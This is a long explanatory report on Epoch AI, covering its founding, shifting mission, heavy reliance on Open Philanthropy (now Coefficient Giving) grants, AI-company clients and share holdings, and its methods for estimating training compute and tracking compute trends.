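# Epoch AI: founding, funding and role in measuring AI trends

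## How Epoch AI began and the terms its work uses

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group based in San Francisco that measures how fast artificial intelligence is developing. It keeps public databases of AI models, the chips and data centres behind them, and the models' test scores, and it publishes analyses and forecasts based on this data. Governments, journalists, forecasters and AI companies use the figures, so it matters who pays for them. Most of the donated money listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* comes from one philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Epoch also sells its work to clients including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models it scores. Its independence was publicly disputed over FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid Epoch to produce. Epoch disclosed the payment only to contributors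 who asked, and its director, Jaime Sevilla, called this a mistake in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). In the same year, a co-founder and three other employees left to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for automating work with AI, and Sevilla explained that Epoch was not a company incubator.

Most readers encounter Epoch AI's work through short publications. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) counts 38 short notes that each explain one chart, 40 newsletter issues, and 14 longer reports and papers published in 2025. Two entries from November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* show the range. One estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. The other describes a trial of six AI models on tasks from Epoch's own work, in which no model met the standard the group expects of its employees.

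### The founding

*Making sense of AI* traces Epoch AI to 2021, before it was an organisation, when some volunteers began to collect information on hundreds of machine learning models because they believed the field had too much "hype and vibes" and too little evidence. Sevilla argued in 2025 that, by default, most knowledge about AI stays with a few people who work closely on the technology, while policymakers, journalists and researchers outside the companies get a partial view, and get it late. He recalled that little public analysis of the trends existed when the founders started. Henshall (2024) made the same point in a TIME profile of Sevilla, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, by asking readers to imagine the world planning for climate change on the guesses of pundits and chief executives, with no climate models.

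Sevilla was writing three years later about a gap that his own organisation claims to have filled, so his account needs some evidence from the time. Early in 2022 the volunteers published a paper on the computing power behind more than 100 AI models. By that June, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, the charity Our World in Data, The Economist and the OECD had all featured it. This gives his account a little support, because established publishers of statistics do not usually use a volunteer project's work when they have a better source.

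The volunteers turned the project into an organisation in April 2022, according to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, and soon had a first grant from Open Philanthropy. Epoch announced its launch on its website on 23 June, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Four days later, Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) introduced the group to the forum's readers in *Announcing Epoch*.

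The group named seven founders. Jaime Sevilla, who had studied mathematics and computer science, became director, and Tamay Besiroglu became associate director. The other founders were Anson Ho, who had an undergraduate degree in physics; Pablo Villalobos, who had worked as a software engineer; Marius Hobbhahn; Lennart Heim; and Eduardo Infante-Roldán. The founders' backgrounds included machine learning, statistics, economics, forecasting, physics, and computer and software engineering. The group wanted to hire two to four more people that summer, at salaries from $60,000 to $80,000.

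Epoch was not a separate legal entity at this point. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was its fiscal sponsor, which means that it received Epoch's funding and employed its staff. Fiscal sponsorship lets a small group start work quickly and leaves payroll and accounts to the sponsor.

The announcement also named two advisers, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy and Neil Thompson of CSAIL, the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A version of *Announcing Epoch* on LessWrong, another forum, lists MIT CSAIL as a close collaborator, alongside Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy. The founders removed MIT CSAIL from the EA Forum version, explaining in a footnote that they worked with individual researchers at MIT but had no permission to imply a partnership with the institution. Open Philanthropy stayed on the list. From Epoch's first summer,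 its main funder was therefore also a close collaborator and the employer of one of its two advisers.

### What Epoch counts

The volunteers' catalogue rested on one quantity, training compute, and most of Epoch's later work assumes that the reader knows what it is.

A current AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training. For example, if the training text contains the sentence "Water boils at a hundred degrees", a computer gives the model the first five words and compares its prediction for the sixth with the actual word. The computer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made "degrees" more likely. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. What the model can do afterwards depends heavily on how long the training runs and how much text it uses.

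All of that is arithmetic, which is counted in FLOP. One FLOP (short for floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers by a computer, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. The totals for AI models are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed.

Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips could perform at most 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million operations, or about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of their top speed, the training compute is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who knows the number of chips, the duration and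 the rough efficiency can therefore estimate a figure the company has never published, though an error in any of the three causes a proportional error in the estimate.

Epoch usually reports how fast such quantities grow, either as a yearly growth factor or as a doubling time, and the two are easy to confuse. The yearly growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in twelve months, and the doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. If T is the doubling time in months and g is the yearly growth factor, then g = 2^(12/T) and T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3, which correspond to doubling times of 6 months and about 7.6 months. Over three years, the first rate multiplies spending by 64 and the second by 27, even though the doubling times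 differ by less than two months.

Epoch's estimates for Anthropic also allow a rough check. They put the company's spending at $433 million in 2023 and at an annualised rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Spending therefore grew about 92-fold in a little over three years, or slightly more than fourfold a year.

Compute measures what goes into a model, whereas a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models' performance. In 2025, Epoch AI completed FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of 50 mathematics problems at the level of professional research. A model that solves 10 of the 50 scores 20%.

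The score is meaningful only if the model was not trained on the answers. If a developer has the problems and their solutions, these may end up in the training data, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then reproduce a solution it could not have worked out. The usual protection is a holdout set, a group of problems for which some part, usually the solutions, is withheld from developers so that someone else can check the scores independently. If a model solved 90% of the problems its developer had seen but only 40% of the holdout problems, the most likely explanation would be that it had memorized solutions. A small holdout set gives only a rough measure, however. The Tier 4 holdout set has 20 problems, so one lucky answer raises the score by five percentage points.

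### How the stated mission changed

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues planned to gather data on the past two decades of machine learning and extrapolate from it, and to build quantitative models of when advanced AI would arrive. They would use the trends as inputs to the models, and the models to identify which trends deserved attention. Their plans did not include benchmarks. The mission was to "clarify when and how" transformative AI capabilities would come about, where "transformative" meant an effect on society as large as that of the industrial revolution. Epoch hoped to inform grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers with decisions to make about AI strategy.

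By 2025 Sevilla described the mission as "improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI". The mission now covered AI in general rather than only transformative AI, and the task was to describe how AI develops, including its past and present, rather than to answer a question about a future event. The audience had also become society as a whole. Epoch AI has since replaced "trajectory" with "drivers, progress, and impact", which mostly spells out the same idea.

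The first of these changes matters most for a group that wants opposing sides to trust it. Asking when and how transformative AI will arrive assumes that it will, which many people don't accept. Someone who expects AI to stall can still use a record of its trajectory. The group also kept forecasting. In 2025 it published an economic model of what widespread automation might do and a long report for Google DeepMind on where current trends would lead by 2030.

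The new wording predates the disputes over OpenAI's money and over Mechanize, so it was not a response to them. Epoch described itself in its report for 2022 as a group "forecasting the development of transformative Artificial Intelligence", and had changed this to "investigating the trajectory" of AI by its *2023 Impact Report*.

Epoch's detailed statement of neutrality came only in June 2025, after the trouble had started. In it, Sevilla wrote that Epoch's staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society, and that the organisation takes no side. Epoch doesn't recommend policies, but it will explain what a policy would do. He gave the example of a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. Epoch might estimate how many developers a given threshold would cover, and point out that keeping the number small means raising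 the threshold. He also said that Epoch would continue to take projects that speed AI up or slow it down, provided that their main purpose is public understanding. Epoch is therefore claiming to be neutral in its purpose, not promising that its work will have no effect on the race it measures, which will do little to reassure critics who worry about that effect.

Epoch's attitude to publishing has also changed. A commenter on the 2022 forum announcement worried that studies of AI's growth might excite people into building bigger models. Sevilla replied that, under the policy at the time, any staff member could object to a planned publication, and the group would withhold it if it judged the harm greater than the benefit. If the staff could not agree, they would consult trusted partners. Epoch shared some unpublished work privately with selected readers. Asked how often the policy had been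 applied, Sevilla recalled three long discussions that led to no substantial changes, and at least three other occasions when the group dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to topics he did not name. He also thought that people in AI safety had become too secretive, and that companies had such strong incentives to build larger models that they hardly needed Epoch's encouragement.

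This admission is awkward for an organization that supplies evidence, because readers cannot correct for facts that were deliberately left out. In *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI now commits to publishing all its research by default, with exceptions for paying clients, who may receive private reports, and for sensitive work for governments.

### Size and legal form

At the end of 2022 Epoch had 13 people, equivalent to nine full-time employees. By the end of 2025 it had 21 full-time staff, more than double the 2022 full-time equivalent, though the two counts aren't directly comparable. In March 2026 Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* named 22 people, only three of them founders: Sevilla, Ho and Infante-Roldán. Besiroglu had gone to Mechanize, and Hobbhahn had left earlier to create Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

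Early in 2025 Epoch also separated from Rethink Priorities and became an independent American charity with its own board of directors. As of January 2026 the board had four members. Two of them, Sevilla and the head of operations, María de la Lama, also ran the organisation. The other two were Davidson, the adviser from 2022, and Ajeya Cotra, whose model for forecasting transformative AI was the subject of one of Ho's first articles for the group. Thompson remained a research adviser and did not join the board.

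In *Head of People*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, Epoch AI said it had around 30 people and planned to reach around 70 within six to eight months. That would mean adding more people in that time than it had in the four years since its founding.

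## Who pays for Epoch AI

Epoch AI's plan to more than double its staff in under a year requires a lot of money. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million, nearly as much as in the previous four years combined. Epoch AI lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving, totaling $47.8 million.

### Grants from the main funder

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
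| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 (Epoch's date) or February 2025 (funder's date) | $4,132,488 | General support over two years |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data centre tracker |
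| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | |

About 92% of the total is general support, which a recipient may spend on any part of its work, though the funder still had its own aims. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes Epoch as an organisation that studies trends in machine learning and forecasts transformative AI, and places the grant in a focus area called "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Open Philanthropy said the large grant of April 2023 was for understanding the pace of AI progress and helping to forecast advanced AI and its economic effects. It put that grant in the same focus area, along with the $188,558 for "worldview investigations", its term for research into the broad questions behind its grantmaking. Most of Epoch's donations therefore come from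 a programme that exists because advanced AI may be dangerous, although Epoch itself may be neutral about AI progress.

Epoch dates the $4.13 million grant to April 2024, but Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives an award date of February 2025. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Open Philanthropy also lists the grant as "General Support (2025)".

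Epoch's accounts fit the earlier date, April 2024, better. The group reported raising $10.3 million in 2025, and the donations it dates to that year already total about $10 million. Another $4.13 million would bring them to more than $14 million. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, an older version of the list whose latest entries are from January 2025, also gives the April 2024 date. Open Philanthropy may have promised the money in 2024 and recorded the award only once Epoch was becoming a separate charity, but neither organisation explains the gap, which does not affect the total.

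Open Philanthropy has tended to give Epoch AI at least what it asked for. In its report for 2022, Epoch sought $6.07 million over two years, about $2.64 million for the twelve months from October 2023 and $3.42 million for the next twelve. These figures were revised on 14 February 2023, after some donations arrived and Epoch's budget changed. Open Philanthropy's $6.92 million grant that April exceeded the whole request by about $850,000, or 14%, though some of the extra may have paid for the months before October 2023. The grant came within about two months of the revision and left Epoch with little need to find other donors. Epoch reported raising over $7 million in 2023, and Open Philanthropy's two grants that year account for $7.1 million.

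Epoch's list gives only short labels for the 2026 grants, so a reader has to infer the reasons for them from what Epoch was asking for. In January, Epoch AI (2026) was trying to raise $3 million and said it could make good use of another $10 million. It said larger donations would let it extend its satellite tracking of data centres to China and other countries. Two months later, Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million for the data centre tracker. By September the tracker covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's staff profile *Elliot Stewart*. The funder seems to have paid for something Epoch already wanted to do. The October grant is harder to interpret, because it is more than twice the extra $10 million that Epoch had said it could use nine months earlier.

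### How large the funder's share is

Epoch publishes the names and amounts of seven other donors, who gave $2.2 million in total. The largest gift was $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in January 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to groups concerned with humanity's long-term survival, gave $195,000 in May 2026 and $451,000 that October. Tallinn's gift may also have come through the fund, since Longterm Wiki's grant database entry *Grant to Epoch AI* traces it to one of the fund's rounds. If so, more than half of the $2.2 million came through the fund.

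The rest came in smaller amounts. In January 2025, Likith Govindaiah gave $400,000 for general support, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave $200,000 to test a new benchmark. Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity, paid Epoch $165,000 over two years to track AI models in biology. Carl Shulman gave $100,000 in 2023, and at the end of 2025 Girish Sastry gave the same amount for robotics research.

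The funder gave $47.85 million of the $50.06 million in these donations, or about 96%. Its share was 93% before the October 2026 grants.

Epoch lists only donations of $70,000 or more, so the calculation leaves out smaller gifts, such as the five on the Epoch AI page of the crowdfunding site Manifund, which total $5,975. The list also gives no amount for Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, which funded the pilot of a set of unsolved mathematics problems in December 2025. The missing donations would have to total more than $3 million to bring the share below 90%, which is unlikely.

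Epoch doesn't publish its income from clients, but its annual figures allow a rough estimate. It raised $10.3 million from "donors and collaborators" in 2025, 40% more than in 2024, so it raised about $7.4 million in 2024 and $17.7 million over the two years. The donations it lists for those years add up to $14.2 million. The remaining $3.5 million, about a fifth of the total, must have come from clients, Schmidt Sciences and small donors.

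On this estimate, Open Philanthropy supplied about 72% of everything Epoch raised in 2024 and 2025. The estimate assumes Epoch counted each grant in full in one of those years, and the 40% is rounded, so client income could be a few hundred thousand dollars higher or lower. Even so, 72% describes Epoch's dependence in those years better than 96%, which excludes earnings. The October grant has probably raised the figure again.

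### Dependence on one donor

Epoch spent $5 million in 2025, 70% more than in 2024 but only half of what it raised. Without Open Philanthropy's grants that year, it would have raised about $1.7 million, a third of its spending. Over 2024 and 2025, it raised nearly $10 million more than it spent. Some of that money was meant for later years, but the reserve would have let Epoch keep operating for some time if a disagreement had ended Open Philanthropy's funding.

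The planned expansion would use up this protection. Spending of $5 million with 21 full-time staff is about $240,000 per person. At the same rate, 70 people would cost nearly $17 million a year, and the October grant would last about sixteen months. Epoch would then need another grant of similar size, and no other donor whose gifts it lists has given as much as 3% of that amount at one time.

A funder in this position can influence research without giving instructions. Staff who know that one organisation will decide on the next grant may choose topics it finds useful, or hesitate over a result that would embarrass it. Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch's figures to plan its own AI grants, so it has a reason to want them accurate and opinions about which figures Epoch should produce next.

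A board of directors can limit this kind of influence. When Epoch left Rethink Priorities in early 2025, it gained its own board and became answerable for its own decisions, but the move did little to make it more independent of its funder.

All four directors have had some tie to that funder. Davidson was on its staff in 2022 and Cotra in 2020, as *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* records. These dates do not show whether either still worked there while serving on Epoch's board in 2025. Sevilla and de la Lama have a more direct interest, because the funder's grants pay for most of the organisation they run.

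These two executives also make up half of the board. If each director has one vote, Davidson and Cotra cannot outvote them on matters such as the director's pay or a disputed contract unless one of the executives abstains. A director with no history at Epoch or its funder would make the board a more convincing check on both.

Disclosure is the main safeguard Epoch offers against pressure from its funder, and outsiders can check part of it. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures published the amounts of the four grants for general support and "worldview investigations" made between 2022 and the disputed date, and these match Epoch's list to the dollar. American charities must also make their annual tax returns public, but these show only total income and spending and do not have to name donors. Epoch's discussions with its funder about renewal remain private.

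Someone who suspects Epoch of exaggerating AI's growth to please a funder worried about AI can better test this by downloading the published data and recalculating the trend. But this works only for questions that Epoch chose to study. There would be no data to check if the staff had avoided a topic because the funder would dislike the answer.

### AI companies as clients

Epoch's current list of clients and collaborators includes AI developers, public bodies, investors and other research groups.

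| Client | Work and year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | FrontierMath benchmark (2024/25); audit of FrontierMath data (2026); verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024/25); model evaluations (2025); test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| Blitzy, a software company | Software engineering evaluations (2025) |
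| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations (2024/25) |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK research funder | Short study of chip generations (2025) |
| EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |
| Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm | Consultations (2025/26) |
| Sequoia Capital Global Equities, an investment firm | Research on trends in reinforcement learning (2025) |
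| EPRI, a nonprofit for energy research | Joint report on electricity demand from AI training (2024/25) |
| AI Index, a yearly collection of AI data from Stanford | Joint report on development costs and a study of AI applications (2024/25) |
| METR, which tests the abilities of AI models | Software engineering benchmark (2025) |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic account for eight of the 17 entries, and Epoch scores the models of all four. In 2025 xAI paid Epoch to evaluate its Grok 4 model on mathematics, and Google DeepMind paid for a similar study of Gemini Deep Think. Google DeepMind also commissioned a paper on comparing models that have taken different tests, and Epoch developed its own capabilities index from that work.

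When considering a client, Epoch asks whether the client makes important decisions about AI, whether it can learn from the client, and whether the project will deepen its understanding. It also asks whether it can publish the results, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable, and whether the price is right. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, because charging less would mean its donors were subsidising companies such as Google. Any profit goes back into its work, mostly its public research.

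Some of these rules protect Epoch better than others. The pricing rule is sensible, and it keeps charitable money from subsidising large companies. The preference for influential clients is awkward because it favours the companies whose models Epoch tests, which make some of the most important decisions about AI. Epoch prioritises publication but does not require it. The editorial independence rule covers only outputs that Epoch can publish, so it does not protect private reports to clients.

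The rules have become stricter over time. When Epoch AI published Sevilla's account of how it chose projects in June 2025, his list of questions did not yet include the one about editorial independence. After the dispute over OpenAI's money, he did promise that Epoch would own any benchmark it developed in future and give AI companies equal access to it, either by releasing it publicly or by selling access to any company that wanted it. Epoch would also tell all contributors who was paying, and name the funders when it released a benchmark. It has since committed to disclosing any agreement that gives a company in the industry access to data.

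Sevilla was also considering whether to test companies' models before release. This would teach Epoch's staff a good deal about evaluation, but he worried that confidentiality agreements would stop them from publishing what they learned. The same concern applies to private consulting, because an adviser who has seen a company's plans may know that a published estimate is wrong but be unable to say so.

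Outsiders can check who Epoch's larger clients are, but not what they paid. Epoch publishes no amounts for commissioned work and may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The 2024 Anthropic pilot is in the current list but not in the older *Our Funding*. It may have been too small to include at first, but readers of the older page would not have known that Anthropic was a client.

Donors and clients are also harder to tell apart than the two lists suggest. Sevilla described the work for Sentinel Bio as a paid service, in which the client received a short private report and the public got the data. *Our Funding* listed Sentinel Bio as a collaborator, while the current page lists it as a donor. The payment may legally have been a grant, even though Sentinel Bio received a report in return.

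Clients have less financial power over Epoch than its main funder does. If together they paid at most about $3.5 million over two years, Epoch could lose any one of them and carry on. But their influence on the results may be harder to detect. Anyone who can pay for the computing can repeat Epoch's evaluation of a public model on a public benchmark. Most FrontierMath problems, however, are private, so outsiders cannot rerun the test that interests Epoch's clients most. Other funders have at least supported work on the benchmark. Open Philanthropy paid $70,000 to improve it, and Schmidt Sciences helped fund its newer set of unsolved problems.

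### Shares in AI and chip companies

Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, as part of what it calls a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares will probably do well if AI advances quickly, which is also when its research will matter most. In a boom, for example, AI companies might bid up the salaries of the people Epoch wants to hire, and gains on the shares would help it compete. If AI stalled, the shares might fall, but Epoch would also have less to track.

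The policy makes financial sense, but it means Epoch profits when the industry it measures grows. Epoch publishes estimates of chip sales and data centre construction, and it advises investors. A surprising estimate could in principle affect the price of shares Epoch owns.

The sums are probably modest. If Epoch had put half of the $5.3 million it raised but did not spend in 2025 into AI shares, and these had risen by 10%, it would have gained $265,000, about 5% of that year's spending. One Epoch article is unlikely to move a large chipmaker's shares by close to 10%, so Epoch would have little to gain from distorting a single estimate. Owning AI shares may still make good news about AI easier to believe, and that bias is much harder to measure.

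Epoch's safeguards are diversifying its investments and disclosing its investment policy. It does not say which companies it holds shares in or how much of its money is in them, and its statement contains no rule against buying or selling shares before it publishes a relevant figure. Its annual tax return will not supply the missing details, because a charity must report the total value of its investments but does not have to name the shares. *Our Funding* at least discussed the investments under the heading "Conflict of Interest", alongside Epoch's contracts with AI companies. The current page drops that heading and covers the investments in answer to a question about whether Epoch invests in AI. Epoch could remove much of the doubt fairly easily by publishing the proportion of its funds held in AI shares and banning trades around its own releases.

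A funder worried about AI and companies that sell AI have largely the same interest in how fast Epoch finds AI to be progressing. A programme on the risks of advanced AI looks more urgent when AI is advancing quickly. AI companies want high scores for their models, and their shares rise when investors expect growth. A finding that progress had stalled could weaken the case for the funder's programme, disappoint some of Epoch's clients and reduce the value of Epoch's investments. None of the published grants or contracts shows that Epoch has distorted a figure for these reasons. If its finances do bias its work, the most likely result is that its estimates of AI progress are too high. Whether outsiders could catch such an error depends on how Epoch makes its estimates.

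## Estimating training compute and tracking data centres

Epoch AI keeps its estimates of training compute in a free public database, with notes on how it made each one. Epoch AI says the database runs from 1950 to the present and held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. A growth rate recalculated from it still depends on Epoch's choice of models, and on its guesses where companies have published nothing.

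### Which models count

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives three conditions for entry. A model must learn from data, someone must have trained it, and reliable documents must show that it existed. SNARC, a learning machine that Marvin Minsky built in the early 1950s, qualifies, but his thesis on the theory of such machines does not because it contains no trained model.

Epoch usually charts subsets of the database. A model counts as notable if it has more than 5,000 academic citations or more than a million monthly users, if it was the best available at a task of real interest, or if it mattered historically. It also counts if training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Staff can add other models they judge equally important. Epoch AI's *Overview* (2025) defines two further groups by training compute alone.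 Frontier models were among the ten largest when they came out, and large-scale models used at least 10²³ FLOP, a figure that also appears in some AI rules.

The cost test makes the notable models unrepresentative of how much compute AI models use in general, because it admits models for having used a lot of it. A cheap model is included only if it is popular, widely cited, historically important or unusually good at something. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch also prefers to record the version that used the most compute. The notable models therefore show how fast training compute has grown for well-known and expensive models, not for typical ones. This matters less for Epoch's headline trend, which is meant to describe only the largest language models.

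Epoch also gives two different citation thresholds for "notable" models. The threshold is 1,000 citations in its introduction to the database and 5,000 in the detailed criteria. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which lists revisions up to July 2025, doesn't list a change to the threshold. Someone who repeats an older analysis with today's "notable" label may get a different set of models without knowing why.

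The database's coverage is best for recent work on language and images. It has 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, but only 215 models of any kind from before 2010. An automated search looks for new models every week, and staff try to add the most prominent within days. In its plans for 2026, Epoch AI said it would concentrate on the leading companies and give less attention to other developers, so coverage of smaller models may get worse.

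Each record gives the model's date and sources, along with its parameters, training data and training compute where Epoch can find or estimate them. A copy of the database on DataHub, a site that hosts public datasets, also has fields for the power the hardware drew, how much of its peak speed it reached, and the method used to estimate compute.

Epoch labels records as Confident, Likely or Speculative. It is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a Confident estimate, 10 of a Likely one and 31 of a Speculative one. A Speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a 90% range of about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single label covers a record's compute, parameters and amount of data, and is based on the least certain of the three.

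Such errors matter less for a trend than for a single model. Random errors of a factor of 3 mostly cancel out across many models, and they are small compared with, say, ten-thousandfold growth in compute. But the errors do not cancel out if Epoch's guesses about recent, secretive companies are all too high or all too low.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Epoch records a developer's own figure for training compute when there is one. Otherwise, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, it either counts the operations the training required or estimates them from the chips that performed them. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, for outsiders to try both methods.

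To count the operations, Epoch starts from what happens to each token, a word or piece of a word. The model multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results, so each parameter accounts for about two operations per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, or four more operations. The total is six:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

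Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's figure.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate 18 times too large.

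The second method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

Training compute = chips × time × peak speed × share of peak achieved

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, a public summary of how it made the model, lists 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which covers the first two terms. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers Meta used, and Meta reported reaching 38% to 43% of that speed. At 40%, the total is 30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40, or about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

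The second estimate is 16% higher than the first. The most likely reason is that Meta's percentages describe the chips while training was running, whereas the chip-hours include time lost to failures. During one 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions and spent a little over 90% of the time on useful training. Subtracting a tenth lowers the second estimate to about 4.0 × 10²⁵. The rest of the gap could come from later stages of training, if Meta included them in the chip-hours, or from operations the formula leaves out, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer.

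A 16% gap is well within the factor of 3 that Epoch allows even for a Confident record. But Meta supplied every figure in both calculations, so their agreement shows only that Meta's numbers are consistent with one another. Outsiders still have to trust the company about the amount of data and the chip-hours.

Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because developers often don't report what share of peak speed their chips reached, and Epoch then has to assume one. It considers 30% to 50% typical of large training runs. Assuming the wrong number format can cause a bigger error. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so wrongly assuming that Llama was trained in 8-bit would have doubled the estimate.

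### Models whose developers publish nothing

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. That July the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% of their peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. With these figures, the hardware formula gives 1.9 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch's entry is 2.1 × 10²⁵.

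That range looks narrower than the range for many open models, but it holds only if the report was right. Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate Speculative because it relies on second-hand reporting. Epoch gives every Speculative record a margin of a factor of 31 in each direction. For GPT-4, that runs from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or from about a fiftieth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute to 17 times as much. Because the margin is the same for every Speculative record, it may be too wide for GPT-4 in particular.

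When not even leaked information is available, Epoch estimates a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It collects scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute and uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the closed model's score. It checks the method by hiding some known scores and seeing whether the estimates remain reasonable. It then combines the result with anything it knows about the developer's hardware.

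This works only if the closed model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to draw the curve. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes DeepSeek-V3 as the best open model of its kind when it came out, although it used a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best. A curve drawn through Llama models would have put DeepSeek-V3's compute at least ten times too high. Epoch tries to compare models of similar efficiency, but a company that hides its compute usually hides its training methods too. Epoch also warns users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are derived from those scores.

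### From three eras to the present trend

The database began as the data for a single paper. Sevilla, Heim, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 important models going back to 1952. The six authors were all among Epoch's seven founders. They divided the history into three periods:

| Period | Doubling time of training compute | Yearly growth factor |
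|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | About 21 months | 1.5 |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | About 6 months | 4 |
| Large-scale models, from late 2015 | About 10 months | 2.3 |

In the first period, training compute roughly followed Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Compute grew mainly because computers were improving. Growth sped up around 2010, when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, began to win competitions and attract money. In late 2015, companies started a separate line of very large models, beginning with versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. These models needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time, but their compute grew more slowly.

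The trend estimate for the third period is the least certain. Models counted as large-scale if their compute exceeded that of others from around the same date by a chosen margin, and fewer than 20 qualified. A different margin would have changed the estimated growth rate. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs since 2012 doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year.

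Later data has not supported the slower growth of the third period either. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The 2022 paper's rate for large models, a doubling every ten months, would have multiplied compute by about 150 in six years, whereas Epoch finds an increase of around 10,000-fold since 2020. The comparison is not exact, because the paper also included game-playing systems and other kinds of model, but a forecast based on its rate would still have been far too low.

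The choice between notable and frontier models makes less difference. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a growth rate of 4.4-fold a year for notable models since 2010. The two figures cover different years, so comparing them does not resolve the selection problem, but rapid growth is clearly not confined to the few top models.

Companies have increased training compute by using more chips, using better ones and training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. The longest runs should reach nine months around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

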